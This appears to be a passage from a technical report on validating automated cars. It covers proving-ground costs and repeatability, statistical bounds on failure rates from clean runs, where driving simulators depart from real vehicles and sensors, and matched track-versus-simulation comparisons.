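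The gain of 3.5 times in exposure to critical situations came from a different comparison. The researchers drew 20 sets of starting conditions from data on human driving and 20 from a distribution that favours small gaps, and ran all 40 on the track. Severe conflicts, with a PET below 2.3 seconds, made up 0.2 of the first group and 0.9 of the second, which is 4.5 times the first share, or an increase of 3.5 times. Most of the gain probably comes from the choice of conditions, since a distribution that favoured small gaps less strongly would have produced a smaller one.

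The 2.3-second threshold would count as cautious at Mcity, but the two teams measure different things. Zhang's target is 3.65 metres long, so at 3 m/s it takes 1.2 seconds to clear a point. If the target goes first, an arrival gap of 2.3 seconds leaves the turning car a margin of at most 1.1 seconds.

A reactive target also makes cars harder to compare, because it moves differently against each one, while a preset target repeats the same movements. Preset paths are therefore better for ranking many cars, and reactive ones for finding weaknesses in a single car. In one of Zhang's runs, the turning car went first without a collision but left so little time that the target had to brake, a weakness that a simple pass result would miss.

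### Why two runs of the same case differ

The software itself can behave differently when the same test is repeated. In simulated tests of its own left turn, Autoware collided in seven of 273 runs (2.56%), which were 91 cases run three times each. Seven is not a multiple of three, so at least one case must have ended in a collision on some attempts and not on others. If a car hits the dummy in one run out of three on average, a single run misses the fault two times in three, and three runs still miss it 30% of the time.

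The target's radar return can also vary between sessions. Rossman, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Pedestrian Test Mannequin Radar Cross-section Repeatability Evaluation*, measured an adult and a child dummy for NHTSA in ten sessions, taking them apart and rebuilding them each time. A robotic cart carried two car radars towards the dummy, from 40 metres away to 4 metres. The researchers then calculated how much of the measured radar cross-section curve lay within example limits from the ISO pedestrian standard. For the adult dummy facing one of the radars, the share ranged from 7% in one session to 100% in others. When the dummy stood side-on, as a crossing pedestrian would, the share was at least 84% in every session.

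Metal reflectors of known strength gave steady readings throughout, so Rossman and colleagues attribute the variation to the dummies. This may be only part of the explanation. When they averaged measurements from three radar heights instead of using one, the worst combination improved to 100% in nine of ten sessions. Radar waves that bounce off the road can strengthen or cancel the direct reflection, depending on the sensor's height and distance. A car on a test track has its radar at one height, so its readings aren't averaged this way. The dummies also stood still, so the measurements don't show the effect of moving legs.

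Dummy cars seem more consistent. Zeits, in *Vehicle Test Device Radar Return Characteristics*, reports on two models that NHTSA's researchers rebuilt and then struck 50 times at 20 km/h. One stayed entirely within the ISO limits after every set of impacts. The other was only 80% within them from one angle after 40 impacts, but 100% after 50. Wear would not have reversed, so the drop more likely came from how the crew reassembled the target.

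Weather limits when a team can test and causes variation between the tests it does run. Rossman and colleagues measured only between 0 and 38 °C, without rain or standing water and with gusts no stronger than 20 mph (32 km/h). On some days, weather and lack of time still kept them from running the planned two sessions. Changes in grip have a larger effect on the car. With the dry-road limit of 7.06 m/s², the Tesla could stop from 8.94 m/s in 5.7 metres. On a damp patch that allowed only 5 m/s², it would need 8 metres, so a high-risk case could become impossible if the track got damp between runs.

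Light changes more gradually. The sun moves about 15 degrees an hour, so a camera with a clear view of the dummy in the first run may face glare a few hours later. A team comparing two software versions can alternate them so that both are tested in similar light and at similar asphalt temperatures. If it runs one version in the morning and the other in the afternoon, it can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the software or the time of day.

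## What full-scale trials cost and how much a few runs can prove

Repeating a track test in different light, or alternating two software versions, takes track time. The cost of that time limits how many runs a team can make, and therefore what it can prove from the results.

### What a day on the track costs

Mcity (2022) charged companies outside its membership $7,505 a day for the whole track, $170 an hour each for a driver and a technician, and $1,288 a day for one of its vehicles. An eight-hour day with all of these came to $11,513, about two-thirds of it for the track. At the member rates from November 2025 in Mcity's *How to schedule time on the test track*, the same day costs $6,784. Government agencies now pay the member rate for the track, $4,506 a day, which is 44% more than the $3,127 they paid three years earlier.

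Simulation also avoids the costs of prototypes, transport to the proving ground and travel, according to Mercedes-Benz project manager Nils Katzorke in Iggulden (2023), *Mercedes-Benz shares its approach to proving ground testing for automated vehicles*. Simulated tests can run in parallel, whereas a prototype makes one run at a time.

The crew spends much of the day between runs, bringing the car back, returning the platform to its start, comparing the logs with the plan and, after a collision, rebuilding the dummy. Suppose each run takes ten minutes, including this work, and setup takes two hours. An eight-hour day then yields 36 runs at about $320 each. A half day costs half as much but yields only 12 runs, because setup still takes two hours, so each run costs about $480. At 36 runs a day, the 100,000 cut-ins that a simulator can work through would take 2,778 days and cost $32 million.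 Runs that miss their planned starting conditions add to the total.

High-speed tests need long roads. A car accelerating at 2 m/s² covers 225 metres before it reaches 108 km/h. The car and the target then need ten seconds at steady speed to settle into position, which takes another 300 metres. The cut-in takes about 100 metres and a gentle stop about 150, so the test needs nearly 800 metres of straight road.

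The targets also have limits. Euro NCAP's dummy car can be hit at a closing speed of up to 120 km/h. A car at 108 km/h can safely hit it while it stands still, but two vehicles meeting head-on at 80 km/h each close at 160 km/h. The platform must also match the speed of the vehicle it imitates, which is 72 km/h for the cut-in but could be twice that for a car overtaking on a German motorway.

Rain can cancel a day of testing, but a developer whose operational design domain includes rain needs to test in it. Katzorke describes Mercedes-Benz teams that are working to reproduce heavy rain at the track, and expects tests in rain, fog, snow and low sun to become more important. Katzorke adds that no proving ground can reproduce every road condition, because the world has more than 64 million kilometres of road.

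### Waymo's Arizona proving ground

A few companies buy their own proving grounds. In June 2026 the driverless-taxi company Waymo bought a 5,500-acre one in Wittmann, Arizona, for $220 million, according to Electrek's *Waymo buys Apple's abandoned self-driving car proving ground for $220M* (2026). Apple had rented the site for years before buying it for $125 million in 2021, and it gave up its car project in 2024. The site was originally a Chrysler proving ground (Vanek 2026, *Waymo buys Phoenix-area testing grounds*).

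The price works out at $40,000 an acre. The city course covers 115 acres, about 2% of the site. The rest includes a freeway course, a 35-acre vehicle dynamics area and a four-mile oval. A car at 108 km/h laps the oval in about three and a half minutes, so a crew that can reset the target within a lap can keep testing without stopping the car.

METRO Magazine put the investment in Mcity at about $10 million when it opened. Waymo's $220 million would pay for renting Mcity every day for 80 years at its 2022 non-member rate, so saving on rental can't be the main reason for the purchase. A company that owns its track gets long roads, privacy and control of the schedule.

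Waymo already had close to 4,000 cars in more than ten US cities, but it can't choose the situations they encounter on public roads the way it can on a track. Waymo told reporters it would use the site to test cars without a human driver, test how they control their motion, and train staff.

### Risk to drivers and crew

Soft targets remove much of the danger of a collision. If a car weighing 1,800 kilograms hits Euro NCAP's 110-kilogram dummy at 100 km/h, it loses at most about 6 km/h. Hitting a parked car of its own weight would slow it by about 50 km/h, enough to injure the people inside. The remaining dangers are sudden swerves, unexpected software behavior, and the presence of people resetting equipment on the track. Clearing everyone off the track before each run is one reason runs take so long.

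Intertek's *Arizona Proving Ground Test Track Usage Agreement* is a template contract for a different track in Wittmann, which Toyota also uses. It puts nearly all the risk on the customer, who must carry $5 million of general liability cover per incident, provide drivers with clean driving records and repair any damage to the track. The operator alone decides how much damage there is. Everyone who enters must sign a waiver accepting the risk of injury and death. The operator may change the schedule, because several companies can use the track at once. It may also stop a test it considers unsafe, and it keeps the fee if the customer broke the safety rules.

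The contract forbids customers to film or photograph the track without permission. This protects unreleased cars, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to learn how often people get hurt. Damage to targets is easier to document. The dummy cars in NHTSA's repeated-impact tests remained usable, but they were hit at 20 km/h, and a failed motorway test could involve a much faster impact.

### What a clean series of runs proves

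Suppose a car completes *n* independent runs of a scenario without failing. If its true chance of failing a run is *p*, the chance of such a clean series is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean series would happen only one time in 20:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Three hundred clean runs therefore give an upper bound of 1% on *p*. The table also shows the cost, assuming 36 runs a day at $11,513 a day.

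| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Track days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1 | $12,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 9 | $104,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 84 | $967,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 834 | $9.6 million |

Each tenfold reduction in the upper bound on the failure rate costs ten times as much. The five child-crossing cases that the Tesla passed at Mcity rule out only failure rates above 45%. Even that conclusion is too strong, because Liu and colleagues did not draw the cases at random.

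The 95% is the chance that the test catches a car that fails 1% of the time, not the chance that a car that passes is better than that. A car that fails 1% of the time would still pass 300 runs in a row about once in 20 attempts. If ten developers with such cars each ran the test, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of them passed.

A test that allows one failure needs about 473 runs to support the same 1% bound, and the team has to choose that number in advance. If it plans 300 runs, sees one failure and then extends the test to 473, a car with a 1% failure rate has a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%. If the team changes the software to fix the fault, the count starts again from zero.

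### The same rule for road miles

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to public roads by treating each mile as a run. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles. An automated fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no worse than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

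Less severe outcomes need fewer miles because they are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a crash, would be enough. Estimating a rate takes many more miles than showing that it is below a limit. Estimating a fatality rate near the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, during which about 96 people would die.

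If Waymo's 4,000 cars drove as continuously as Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet, they would cover 275 million miles in about 115 days. Real taxis stop to charge and wait for passengers, so a year is more realistic. The distance is now feasible, but a fleet of that size is already carrying the public, so Kalra and Paddock's objection to road driving as proof of safety before release still stands.

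Specialists still argue about the calculation. In a mailing-list exchange, the safety researcher Phil Koopman called it dated and pointed to later work on its limits. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that neither the questions nor the answers were out of date, and that aerospace researchers had reached the same conclusion decades earlier. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the RAND estimates, and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, use the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This affects the estimate of billions of miles needed to show an improvement over human drivers, but not the figure of 275 million miles, which uses only the chance of seeing no deaths.

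### From runs to crashes per mile

Track runs and road miles fit together once each scenario has a frequency. If scenario *i* occurs *fᵢ* times per mile and the system crashes in a fraction *pᵢ* of those encounters, the crash rate per mile is

*R* = *f*₁*p*₁ + *f*₂*p*₂ + … + *f*ₖ*p*ₖ.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, describe a similar split in ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise even when no component has broken, with frequencies taken from road data and failure rates from track tests.

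Suppose a dangerous kind of cut-in occurs once in 10,000 miles. After 300 crash-free test runs, the upper bound on crashes from this cut-in is 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one per million miles. Getting the same bound on the road would take 3 million crash-free miles, during which a car would meet the cut-in about 300 times. At 25 mph, that would take one car nearly 14 years, compared with nine days for the 300 runs on the track. The frequency of the cut-in is also an estimate. If the bounds from the road data and the track runs each have 95% confidence, the combined bound has at least 90%.

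One crash per million miles is more than half the rate of reported crashes for human drivers, and this is only one scenario. Adding up 50 such bounds would give 50 crashes per million miles, far worse than human driving. That sum is too pessimistic, because it assumes the system is as bad as the evidence allows in every scenario at once. Such a system would almost never get through all 15,000 runs without a crash. The chance that the whole series is clean is roughly e to the power of −(*n*₁*p*₁ + … + *n*ₖ*p*ₖ), so the 95% limit applies to the sum in the brackets, which can't exceed 3. The highest crash rate that fits the evidence is then

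*R* ≤ 3 × the largest value of *fᵢ*/*nᵢ*.

With 50 scenarios that each occur once in 10,000 miles, and 300 clean runs of each, the upper bound on the total crash rate is one per million miles. By the same formula, a scenario that occurs twice as often needs twice as many runs. At the earlier rates, 15,000 runs would take 417 days and cost $4.8 million. Teams can do better with importance sampling, which tests dangerous cases more often than they occur and then reweights the results.

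Showing that deaths stay below a limit takes more runs. Human drivers cause about one death for every 174 reported crashes. If crashes in the cut-in scenario were equally severe, keeping its deaths below a tenth of the human total would require a failure rate below 0.19%, and showing that would take about 1,600 runs without a failure. Motorway crashes are probably worse than average, so more runs would be needed.

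### Scenarios that nobody listed

The sum covers only the listed scenarios. If the list omits a situation that occurs once in 100,000 miles, such as a van pulling in with a trailer, and the system crashes half the time, that situation adds five crashes per million miles. That is five times the bound for all 50 listed scenarios together, and clean runs of those scenarios would not reveal the problem, however many were done.

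A longer list of scenarios helps, but it is still finite. Al Bayan (2026), an Emirati newspaper, reports that a test site opened in Dubai in September 2026 offers 248 scenarios. The controlled zone can stage 195 of them, including 52 that the designers added by improving the original layout. Passing all 195 would not show that a car could handle a scenario outside that set.

Road driving can put an upper limit on how often situations missing from a team's scenario list occur. If the team drives 300,000 new miles and meets no unlisted situation, the 3/*n* rule bounds the combined frequency of such situations at one in 100,000 miles. In the worst case, the system crashes in all of them, which would add ten crashes per million miles. Lowering that to one crash per million miles would take 3 million miles without an unlisted situation. Betschinske and colleagues doubt that a complete scenario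 description is possible at all, and expect some dependence on road testing to remain even if scenario methods improve.

Some failures aren't tied to a particular scenario. Betschinske and colleagues give the example of an automatic emergency brake that triggers when there is no hazard, which can happen on any stretch of road and cause a rear-end crash. Testing for such failures is naturally measured in miles, and the distance needed is 3 divided by the acceptable failure rate per mile, as in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. An empty test track is a poor place to look for false braking because it lacks the bridges, signs and shadows that might trigger it.

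### Runs that miss the real variety

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the runs are random draws from the scenario as it occurs on the road. Suppose a fifth of cut-ins happen in the dark or in rain, and the system fails a tenth of those and none of the others. Its real failure rate is 2%. If the team did all 300 runs on dry afternoons, the system would pass every one, and the team would report an upper bound of 1%.

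Betschinske and colleagues value proving grounds because they provide realistic data, can stage rare events on demand and work with any black-box car. They count the simplified surroundings as the main drawback, and also list the cost, the difficulty of coordinating several targets, and weather that nobody can reproduce. They reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing and found none that could fully replace it.

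Interpolating between tested values is also risky, because a vehicle that passes cut-ins at 20 and 22 metres may still fail at 21. Betschinske and colleagues cite evidence that results don't always vary smoothly, and found no method that guarantees they do.

Runs on the same day also share the same sunlight, tyres, calibration and assembled dummy, so they aren't fully independent. If failures depend mainly on something that changes from day to day, such as the light, 300 runs over nine days are closer to nine independent samples than to 300. Nine independent samples without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 28% on the failure rate. Spreading the runs over more days and several sites would help, but each extra day adds set-up time and track hire.

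## Where simulated driving departs from the real car

A team can easily change the light, rain and grip between simulator runs, so it can cover conditions that nine days on a track would miss. But adding runs doesn't average out the simulator's errors. If the simulated brakes respond too quickly, for example, they do so in every run.

### Tyres and brakes

A simulator usually represents grip with a friction coefficient *μ*, the largest braking force a tyre can deliver divided by the weight it carries. If *t* seconds pass before the brakes act, a car at speed *v* stops within

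*d* = *vt* + *v*² / (2*μg*),

where *g* is 9.81 m/s². At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and *μ* = 0.9, the braking alone takes 10.9 metres. Take a test case in which the simulated car only just stops before hitting a stationary one. If the real road gives *μ* = 0.8, braking takes 12.3 metres, which is 1.4 metres more. If the real car also needs 0.1 seconds longer to start braking, it travels another 1.4 metres at full speed. It then reaches the stationary car with 2.8 metres of braking still to do. With *s* for that missing distance, the impact speed is

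*u* = √(2*μgs*),

which gives 6.6 m/s, or 24 km/h.

| What the simulator got wrong | Missing distance | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| Friction (0.9 instead of 0.8) | 1.4 m | 17 km/h |
| Delay (0.1 s too short) | 1.4 m | 18 km/h |
| Both | 2.8 m | 24 km/h |

Small shortfalls matter because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres. With *μ* = 0.8, a car that needs another half metre to stop hits the obstacle at 10 km/h. The stopping-distance error due to friction also grows with the square of speed, so at 100 km/h it is 5.5 metres, compared with 2.8 metres from the delay.

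A real car's grip changes with temperature, dirt and the shift of weight onto the front wheels. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) lists simplified tyres, constant friction and idealised brakes and steering as common shortcuts in simulation, and treats the resulting errors as negligible in city driving but large near the limit of grip. An emergency stop in a city is also near that limit, so a model that reproduces ordinary driving well may still be wrong in the cases that matter most for safety.

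In *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026), simulations with altered tyre models missed a real car's largest sideways error by 0.3 to 0.4 metres, or more than 40%. The real error always peaked at the same point on the track, perhaps because of wind or a dirty surface that no model included. The comparison used a single real lap, so the exact percentage is unreliable. Sometimes the simulator lacks a model of the test car. In *Sim-to-real transfer and reality gap modeling in model predictive control*, Daza, Izquierdo and colleagues (2023) used a simulated Toyota Prius in place of their real Citroën C4.

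A proving-ground test fully exposes errors in simulated tyres and brakes because the car brakes with its own tyres on a real road, but the result holds only for that surface on that day.

### Delays in computing and actuation

Some simulators pause the simulated world while the driving software computes, so the car's decisions take no simulated time. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025) reports an average of 522 milliseconds from perception to decision on a full-size automated vehicle running Autoware, including 369 milliseconds for passing messages between programs. If the simulator in the braking example had the friction exactly right but left out the full 522 milliseconds, the real car would still hit the stationary one at 41 km/h.

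He and Shi replaced the message passing between programs with shared memory, which cut the average to 290 milliseconds. They calculate that this shortens an emergency stop from 64 km/h by 4.1 metres. So a change in how programs exchange data can matter more than the friction error in the braking example, but a paused simulator would not show its effect.

Adding a fixed delay to the simulator corrects the average delay but leaves out the occasional slow cycle, which may occur during an emergency. The brakes and steering add further delay. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes how commands that work in simulation can arrive late or make the motion unstable when they pass through real motors and gears.

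Researchers have paid little attention to timing. The review by Lambertenghi and colleagues includes 179 studies that try to reduce the reality gap, but only two of them emulate computing delays. A track test includes every delay if the car runs its final computers and software. However, the delays may be shorter on an empty track than in traffic, because some perception and prediction programs take longer when there are more road users.

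### Camera images

CARLA, an open-source driving simulator common in research, renders camera images from three-dimensional models of roads, buildings and vehicles. It computes how light falls on each surface and approximates the lens and exposure. Its streets are cleaner and more uniform than real ones, and a basic camera model leaves out many real effects, such as dirt, droplets and stray reflections on the glass.

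Because of these omissions, the real car can brake later than the simulated one. Suppose the software recognises a pedestrian at 40 metres in a simulated image but only within 30 metres in a blurred real one. At 50 km/h, the car covers those 10 metres in 0.7 seconds, which is seven times the delay in the braking example.

For *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026) pointed cameras, lidars and radars at fixed targets on a British site for two years. On one October day, the camera image was at times blurrier in rain below 7 mm/h than in a much heavier shower earlier that morning, because of droplets on the window in front of the camera. A simulator that only increases blur with rain rate would wrongly show more blur in the heavier shower. The sensors also took time to recover after the heavy rain, probably because the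 windows and targets were still wet.

Simulated rain can still affect a detector in the same direction as real rain. In *Impact of Environmental Conditions on YOLOv8-Based Traffic Sign Detection*, rain added to clear recordings and real rain on the same road both made a detector miss many more signs.

On a track, the camera and the light are real, but the scenery is sparse and the pedestrian is usually a dummy. Track tests can also include wet roads. *SemanticSpray++* (2024) describes recordings made on an empty airstrip, 20 to 30 metres behind a car or van driving at 50 to 130 km/h. Spray blurred the images, and sunlight reflecting off the wet surface sometimes hid the vehicle ahead.

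### Lidar in rain and spray

*Introducing a Development Method for Active Perception Sensor Simulations* (Hofrichter, Elster and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels of detail in sensor models. A low-fidelity model takes the simulator's list of objects and removes those out of view or hidden. A medium-fidelity model adds physical effects and the chance that the sensor misses something. A high-fidelity model traces rays through a three-dimensional scene and produces raw points like those of a real lidar.

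Their own lidar model traces one ray per laser beam, then adds a distance offset and random noise fitted to a real sensor. The team first required the model to match that sensor at least as closely as two other units of the same type did. The model failed most of the distance checks. The team concluded that three sensors were too few to set a sensible limit and switched to the manufacturer's tolerance of 3 centimetres, which the model met. The checks covered one beam hitting a flat target up to 90 metres away in an indoor corridor, so they show little about how the model performs on wet roads.

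Raindrops scatter a lidar's laser light, which weakens the return from the car ahead and creates false points in the air. In *REHEARSE-3D*, Raisuddin, Holmblad and colleagues (2026) tested programs that find and remove these points, using both computed rain added to clear lidar scans and sprinkler rain at CARISSMA, a test centre in Ingolstadt, Germany. The score is the number of points correctly marked as rain, divided by all points that are rain or were marked as rain. In heavy rain, a filter based on simple statistics scored 78% on the computed rain and 19% on the sprinkler rain, while a neural network scored almost 100% and 95%, respectively. A team working only in simulation might have accepted the simple filter, which missed most of the raindrops in the sprinkler rain and removed many real points.

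False points left in a lidar scan can look like an obstacle. *Impact of Multi-Scattered LiDAR Returns in Fog* describes unintended braking as the worst result of the same problem in fog.

Spray from other vehicles is harder to model than falling rain because it depends on the vehicle, its speed and the water on the road. *Realistic Rainy Weather Simulation for LiDARs in CARLA Simulator* (2023) generates spray particles from a physical model while the simulation runs. That approach would still not reproduce the most serious failure in *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021), in which a machine sprayed water at a test car's sensors. One lidar had no rotating housing to throw the water off and lost 96% of its points when a thin film covered its optics, while the radar was unaffected.

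Reflections cause another kind of error. A laser beam can bounce off a shop window, hit a pedestrian and return the same way, so the lidar places a "ghost" pedestrian behind the glass. According to *Ghost-FWL* (2026), CARLA does not compute such multiple bounces, and simulators that do are slow and inaccurate. Track tests may miss this error too, because few test tracks have rows of shop windows.

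Proving grounds reproduce weather only partly. At CARISSMA, the sprinklers cover up to 112 metres in light rain but only 28 metres at the heaviest setting, which a car at 50 km/h crosses in two seconds. Wind also makes the rain uneven. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements at CARISSMA in which settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm/h produced 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm/h. A car that passes a "50 mm/h" test may therefore have driven through much lighter rain.

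The effect of rain on a sensor depends on drop size as well as the amount of rain. In one experiment that Xia and colleagues review, a lidar detected fewer points on its target as the rain increased, then recovered some of them at the heaviest setting, probably because the operators had changed the nozzles and so the drop size. Raisuddin's team says that sprinkler rain differs from natural rain, though less than computer-simulated rain does.

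### Radar reflections

*Controllable Radar Simulation with Waveform Parameter Embedding* (2025) describes the usual steps of a physical radar simulation. The simulator builds a three-dimensional scene, traces radio waves from the radar to the objects and back, and processes the returns into a grid of distance, angle and speed. *RadarSplat* (2025) reports that solving the full equations for the waves is more accurate but very slow.

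Simulating radar by ray tracing requires data on what each object is made of. A metal barrier and a plastic one of the same shape look alike in a simple 3D model but reflect radar very differently. *Sim2Radar* (2026) describes the need for detailed shapes and known materials as the main obstacle to simulating radar on a large scale, and estimates the materials from photographs.

A simulator can produce too few false radar detections or too many. If it leaves out the waves that bounce off walls and barriers, the software is never tested against the false detections that *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera Radar Datasets* (2025) predicts in some city streets. If it makes barriers reflect too strongly, the simulated car brakes for objects that a real radar would not report. Checking the radar signal alone doesn't show which errors matter, so *A Multi-Layered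 Approach for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Radar Perception* (Ngo, Bauer and Resch, 2021) also examines how three types of radar model affect object-tracking software.

A track test includes the real radar and reflections from the road surface, but it includes reflections from tunnels, parked cars and guard rails only if the site has those objects.

### Positioning errors

A simulator has the car's exact position and can pass it to the driving software unchanged or with random noise added. Daza and colleagues gave their simulated receiver the 2-centimetre precision of the real one. But *The Reality Gap in Robotics* notes that real sensor noise depends on the situation, and that an error at one moment tends to continue into the next.

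Suppose a satellite receiver gives ten positions a second, each typically off by 30 centimetres. If the errors are independent, averaging a second's readings reduces the error to about 10 centimetres. If a nearby building reflects the satellite signals and shifts all ten readings the same way, averaging doesn't reduce the error, and the car may steer 30 centimetres off its line for as long as the reflection lasts. A controller that works well with independent noise in simulation can therefore let the car drift towards the next lane on a real street.

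Researchers have largely ignored the gap between simulated and real positioning. Seven of the 235 studies in Lambertenghi's review examine positioning, and none treats it as the main problem. Proving-ground tests do little to address this, because an open site with its own correction station is close to the best case for satellite positioning. A team can switch off the corrections or block an antenna, but it can't reproduce the errors that occur among tall buildings on a site that has none.

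### Other road users

The simplest way to simulate traffic is to replay recorded vehicles along their original paths. These vehicles do not react, so if the automated car brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the car behind may hit it. Other simulators use rules, such as a formula that sets a driver's acceleration from the gap and the speed of the car ahead. Learned models imitate recorded drivers and can respond to the automated car.

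The choice of driver model can change a test result. Suppose a simulated car brakes hard for a shadow, with another car following 10 metres behind at 50 km/h. If both brake equally hard, the follower needs a gap of at least *vt*, where *v* is its speed and *t* is its driver's reaction time. A simulated driver who reacts in half a second needs 6.9 metres and stops in time, but a human who takes a second needs 13.9 metres and crashes. A simulation in which every follower reacts in half a second would therefore make the needless braking look harmless.

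*Sim2Signal* (2026), which covers traffic lights, uses one traffic simulator as the "real" world for another built for the same purpose and finds that their traffic never matches exactly. Xia and colleagues describe a stricter check, which compares whole distributions, including those of speeds, following distances, near misses and crash types, with real driving data. This can show that a model produces the right mix of behaviour overall, but a model with the right average crash rate may still respond wrongly to a particular cut-in.

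Proving-ground tests show almost nothing about how ordinary drivers behave, because dummies follow set paths, staff drivers know the plan, and the reactive target at Tongji University moves according to a model. Only public roads include drivers who don't know they are part of a test.

### Learned sensor simulation

Learned methods train neural networks on real recordings instead of modeling every surface and light by hand. *SymDrive* (2025) distinguishes neural rendering, which reconstructs an existing scene, from generative models, which create new content.

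Neural rendering works well close to the original recording. *Cam2Sim* (2026) turns a recorded drive into a CARLA test with reconstructed camera images. In one city scenario, these images brought a driving model's behavior closer to its behavior on the real road than CARLA's standard images did. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a planner trained on real images scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on rendered ones, although it identified parts of the scene less accurately in the rendered images. Image errors may therefore have little effect on the planned path.

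*RealEngine* (2025) reports a difference of about 1% in a similar comparison, but it counts only drives that scored above zero. Some of the worst failures, such as causing a collision, score zero, so the comparison leaves out the drives that matter most to a safety tester. An average also can't show whether individual verdicts changed.

Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, can make a simulator's output look more realistic. *NeuralSRender* (2026) applied one to scenes from the CARLA simulator and used the results to train a detector. On real photographs, the detector scored 40.6 out of 100, compared with 35.1 after training on the raw CARLA images. The score combines how many objects the detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. When the diffusion model was guided only by the distances to surfaces, the score fell to 30.9, lower than with the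 raw images. These scores measure how useful the images are for training, which is weaker evidence that a test run on them would give the right verdict.

Driving world models generate the video as the car drives. In *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), the simulator sends the model a map, the positions of other road users and the car's planned path. The model generates the next frames, the driving software responds to them, and the cycle repeats. A developer can change the weather with a text prompt or insert an unusual animal into the first frame, and the model then generates the animal's movement. The movement looks plausible but cannot be checked without a recording of a real animal. Waymo's world model, also introduced in 2026, generates lidar data as well as video.

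NVIDIA's team ran four driving policies through 501 scenes, once with OmniDreams and once with neural rendering, and the policies ranked in the same order both times. This is modest evidence, because three of the policies were the same model with four, two and one cameras. The neural rendering used as the reference was also a reconstruction, and the team counted crashes only while the car was within four metres of its recorded path. Further from that path, neural rendering got much worse while OmniDreams stayed more stable, which is an advantage for testing a car that swerves where the recorded driver did not.

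The remaining errors are large enough to matter. A standard measure of how far generated video differs from real video rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds of a 20-second run to 268.4 in the last five, so a hazard late in the run appears in less realistic images than one at the start.

The four-camera version of OmniDreams generates 16 frames at a time, so the driving software must commit to a path for 533 milliseconds before it receives new images. At 50 km/h, the car covers 7.4 metres in that time. A real car with fresh images might brake sooner, so the simulator can report a crash that the real car would avoid.

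World models also need other software to compute the car's motion. In the OmniDreams tests, a separate physics program did this. If that program had used a friction coefficient of 0.9 for a road where the real value was 0.8, more realistic images would not have corrected the error.

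## Measuring the gap with matched runs on track and in simulation

Errors in a simulator's models of tyres, sensors and traffic combine differently for each car and test case, so a team can't calculate their combined effect and has to measure it. The usual method is a matched run, in which engineers drive a case on the track, log every participant, replay the case in a digital twin of the site with the same driving software, and compare the two runs.

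### Setting up the comparison

The German Aerospace Center did this for VVM, a German research project on testing automated cars. *Empirical Simulation Validation* (Hungar, Temme and colleagues, 2023) describes the tests, which used two full-size research cars. The car under test ran ADORe, an open software toolkit for automated driving, as a Level 4 system. It detected obstacles with three forward-facing lidars and located itself by satellite. The other car acted as traffic and followed a set route. The cars drove seven scenarios, including a parked vehicle blocking the lane and a left turn where the other car had priority.

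In simulation, the team ran the same software on the same digital road map, inside a virtual copy of the site with modelled sensors and a modelled car. The other car followed the path it had driven on the track, and a timed trigger synchronised the two cars. Any remaining difference between the track and simulated runs therefore had to come from the simulated sensors, car or surroundings, or from ordinary variation between runs.

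Replay works well for a target on a preset path, which would have moved the same way whatever the test car did. It works badly for a reactive target like the one at Tongji University, because the logged path includes the target's reactions to the real car. If the simulated car brakes half a second earlier than the real car did, the replayed target still responds to the real car's later braking.

Track runs also never start exactly as planned. If engineers simulate the planned case instead of the one the car drove, they will mistake the crew's timing errors for errors in the simulator. *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes how Volvo Cars dealt with this at AstaZero, a Swedish proving ground. After the runs, the engineers adjusted the parameters of each simulated scenario to fit the data from the real vehicle.

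Each side of the comparison needs several runs. Suppose five track runs bring the car to within 2 metres of the dummy on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres, while 50 simulated runs give 2.6 metres and 0.1 metres. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.4²/5 + 0.1²/50) ≈ 0.18 metres.

The difference of 0.6 metres is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With a single run on each side, the same difference would be only about 1.5 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

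The spread of the distances matters as well as their average. If a run fails when the car comes within 1 metre of the dummy, and the distances follow a bell curve, the real car in this example fails about 0.6% of the time. A simulator with the correct average of 2 metres but a standard deviation of only 0.1 metres would almost never produce a failure.

### Sensor output, path and verdict

A matched run lets engineers compare what the sensors reported, how the car moved and whether it passed the test. The track and simulation runs can match on one of these and differ on another. In the VVM left turn, the simulated and real sensor detections differed, but the car's path was nearly the same and the software made the same decision, to turn before the other car reached the junction.

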